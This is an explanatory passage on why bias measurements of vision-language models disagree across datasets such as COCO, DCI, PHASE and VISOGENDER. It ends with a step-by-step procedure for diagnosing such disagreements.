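Detic and LSeg both build on CLIP, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated programs. Average precision also depends on how common an object is. A program that ranks photographs at random gets an average precision of about 0.10 if 10% of them contain a necktie and about 0.01 if 1% do. Men wear neckties more often than women, so part of the gap on neckties may reflect how common they are in each group's photographs and not the program's ability to recognise them.

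Many of the gaps also matched associations in word2vec, a program that learned from news text which words occur in similar contexts. Gaps that come from text associations would persist when a model is tested on other datasets, unlike gaps that come from a particular collection of photographs. But the match is only a correlation, and people may write about men and neckties together for the same reason that photographs show them together.

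### Other causes of disagreement

In Visual Genome, some photographs of halter swimsuits, which tie at the neck, were labelled "necktie". Hall and colleagues point out that women wear such swimsuits more than men do, so these labels can make a program that recognises ordinary neckties seem worse on women.

Xiang and colleagues also labelled gender differently in their two caption datasets. For COCO, they kept a photograph only if the gender in its captions agreed with the crowd workers' label. DCI has no such labels, so they required two captions of the same photograph to agree on gender. DCI may therefore include people whose gender independent annotators would have found unclear. Phi-3.5-vision was wrong in two of the 38 DCI captions in which it named a gender, compared with one of about 450 on COCO. This difference would fit the explanation, but so few errors are very little evidence.

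Datasets can disagree because their reference captions differ in style. Giving Phi-3.5-vision two random examples raised its BLEU-4 score by 17 points on COCO but only from 6.7 to 7.3 on DCI, although its captions became shorter on both. So if a model wrote longer captions for women than for men, BLEU could show a clear gap on COCO and almost none on DCI.

Sasse, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Bias in Vision Language Models*, found that fairness on one task did not carry over to another, even with the same photographs. They asked models whether people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, had blond hair and whether they wore heavy makeup. LLaVA models were fairer than CLIP on hair but less fair on makeup.

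The result on makeup partly reflects how the team measured fairness. They divided the lowest share of "yes" answers in any group by the highest, so 100% means that all groups got "yes" equally often. Suppose that 60% of the women and 2% of the men in a test wear heavy makeup. A model that answers every question correctly scores 3%, while one that says yes to everybody scores 100%. LLaVA was also about 30 points better than CLIP at recognising heavy makeup, so some of the loss in its fairness score may come from more correct answers.

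Sasse and colleagues added a false description of the people's gender to their VISOGENDER questions. The accuracy of the largest LLaVA model fell from 98.7% to 80.2% on photographs of one person and from 87.8% to 57.1% on photographs of two. These drops show how much one misleading phrase in a prompt can change a result. They are weaker evidence of gender bias, because the published accuracies combine women and men, and a model misled equally often about both would also score badly.

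**Overlap with training data.** Of the 18,889 images in PHASE, 14,275 come from the training portion of Google Conceptual Captions, which developers used to train Oscar and several other models. These models may have trained on three quarters of PHASE's images, along with the captions that serve as references. Their scores could therefore reflect memory as well as skill, especially for whichever group has the more memorable captions. No published result shows how much this changes the gap between groups. Researchers could test for it by comparing results on these images with results on the other 4,614, which come from the validation portion.

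### Tests that hardly need the picture

Tests can also disagree when one measures something other than the model's response to the photograph. Sasse and colleagues checked for this by running several bias tests with and without the images on three LLaVA-1.6 models and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, all from 2024.

In VLStereoSet, a model chooses between captions, one of which fits a stereotype and one of which contradicts it. Without a picture, the four models had bias scores of 50% to 60%. Adding the picture lowered the score by about 5 points for three models and 15 for the fourth. Most of the measured bias therefore seems to come from the wording of the captions.

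On PATA, which pairs photographs of people with flattering and offensive captions, giving models the picture left their accuracy unchanged or reduced it. The team also criticizes the dataset because models were almost perfectly fair without the pictures. This second argument is weaker, because a model that receives no picture has little basis for treating the groups differently. The criticism applies to PATA's ready-made captions, not its photographs, which Howard and colleagues used to collect open-ended descriptions.

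The results on VISOGENDER differed between photographs of one person and photographs of two. The LLaVA models got 96% to 99% right on photographs of one person, so any gap between women and men had to be small. On photographs of two people, they got 77% to 88% right. The two smaller models were 20 and 34 points more accurate for women, averaged over occupations, while the largest was about 6 points more accurate for men. All three use the same image encoder, so the difference in direction probably comes from the language models or their training.

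Sasse and colleagues conclude that the photographs of one person are too easy, but Xiang and colleagues found gaps of 28 and 13 points on them for MiniCPM-o and Phi-3.5-vision. The teams used different models and asked for answers in different ways. Sasse's team offered a choice of complete captions, while Xiang's compared the probabilities of the next word. Running one model both ways would show which of these differences matters.

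Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the caption with the female pronoun about 95% of the time and was right in slightly less than half of cases. The team suspects that Google's safety filters are the cause. This is the largest gap in their study if it is counted as bias, but the model gave nearly the same answer every time, so the result shows almost nothing about how it responds to particular people.

### A procedure for diagnosing a disagreement

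When the gap between groups differs across two datasets, it makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work. The first needs only published numbers, the next two can use saved captions, and only the last requires running the model again.

1. **Check the sample size.** Convert each gap into a number of photographs, and then test whether the two gaps differ from each other by more than chance would allow. It isn't enough that one gap is significant and the other isn't, or that they have opposite signs.
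2. **Align the labels and the metric.** Use the same source of gender labels, the same rule for photographs with several people and the same word list. Treat neutral captions alike, and subtract the groups in the same order.
3. **Reweight the scenes.** Sort the photographs from both datasets into the same few scene types, compare the gaps within each type, and then recalculate the overall gaps for one common mix. Report the effective number of photographs too.
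4. **Rerun the same model with the same prompt.** Use one model version and the same settings on both datasets. If the gaps still differ, change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the prompt, the examples in it or the share of photographs that the model may have seen in training.

Qwen-VL's reversal fails the first check. Its gaps on COCO-gender and DCI differ by 1.78 points, which is within the margin of error of about 4.3 points either way. Nearly all of that error comes from DCI. Detecting a difference of this size with 80% power would require roughly 1,900 DCI photographs per gender instead of 119. Only 371 DCI photographs across both genders met the team's requirements, so a larger dataset would be necessary.

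The apparent disagreement over skin tone also fails the first check. CIDEr scores are higher for lighter-skinned people on COCO, and retrieval is better for darker-skinned people on PHASE. But the PHASE advantage is 0.9 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points, and the uncertainty from the choice of photographs is large on COCO too. Even with more data, the comparison would fail the second check, because captioning and retrieval are different tasks.

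Aligning the metric includes checking the sign, which can be wrong even in the paper that defines it. Sasse and colleagues write in their methods description that a positive score on VISOGENDER means greater accuracy for women. But Gemini nearly always chose the female pronoun and scored −0.92, so a negative score must mean greater accuracy for women, as they also assume when discussing their results. In Xiang and colleagues' tables, a negative gap means more errors on women. Anyone who compared the two sets of numbers without checking the sign would therefore mistake opposite results for agreement.

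The choice of word list can likewise change whether a caption counts as a gender error. Xiang and colleagues count "actor" as a male word, while Tang and colleagues' list of seven words per gender doesn't include it. If a model calls a woman an actor, the caption is a gender error under the first list and neutral under the second. This matters most for PHASE, where "actor" often replaces a name in the reference captions.

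The third check is easiest for PHASE because it has activity labels. For COCO-gender, researchers would have to label the activities themselves or use COCO's object labels instead. Broad scene types work best at first, since dividing 119 photographs into 20 types would leave only about six in each. If the gaps match between the datasets within every scene type but not overall, the mix of scenes explains the disagreement. If they also differ within scene types, the cause may be the prompt, the training data or some feature of the photographs that the scene types don't capture.
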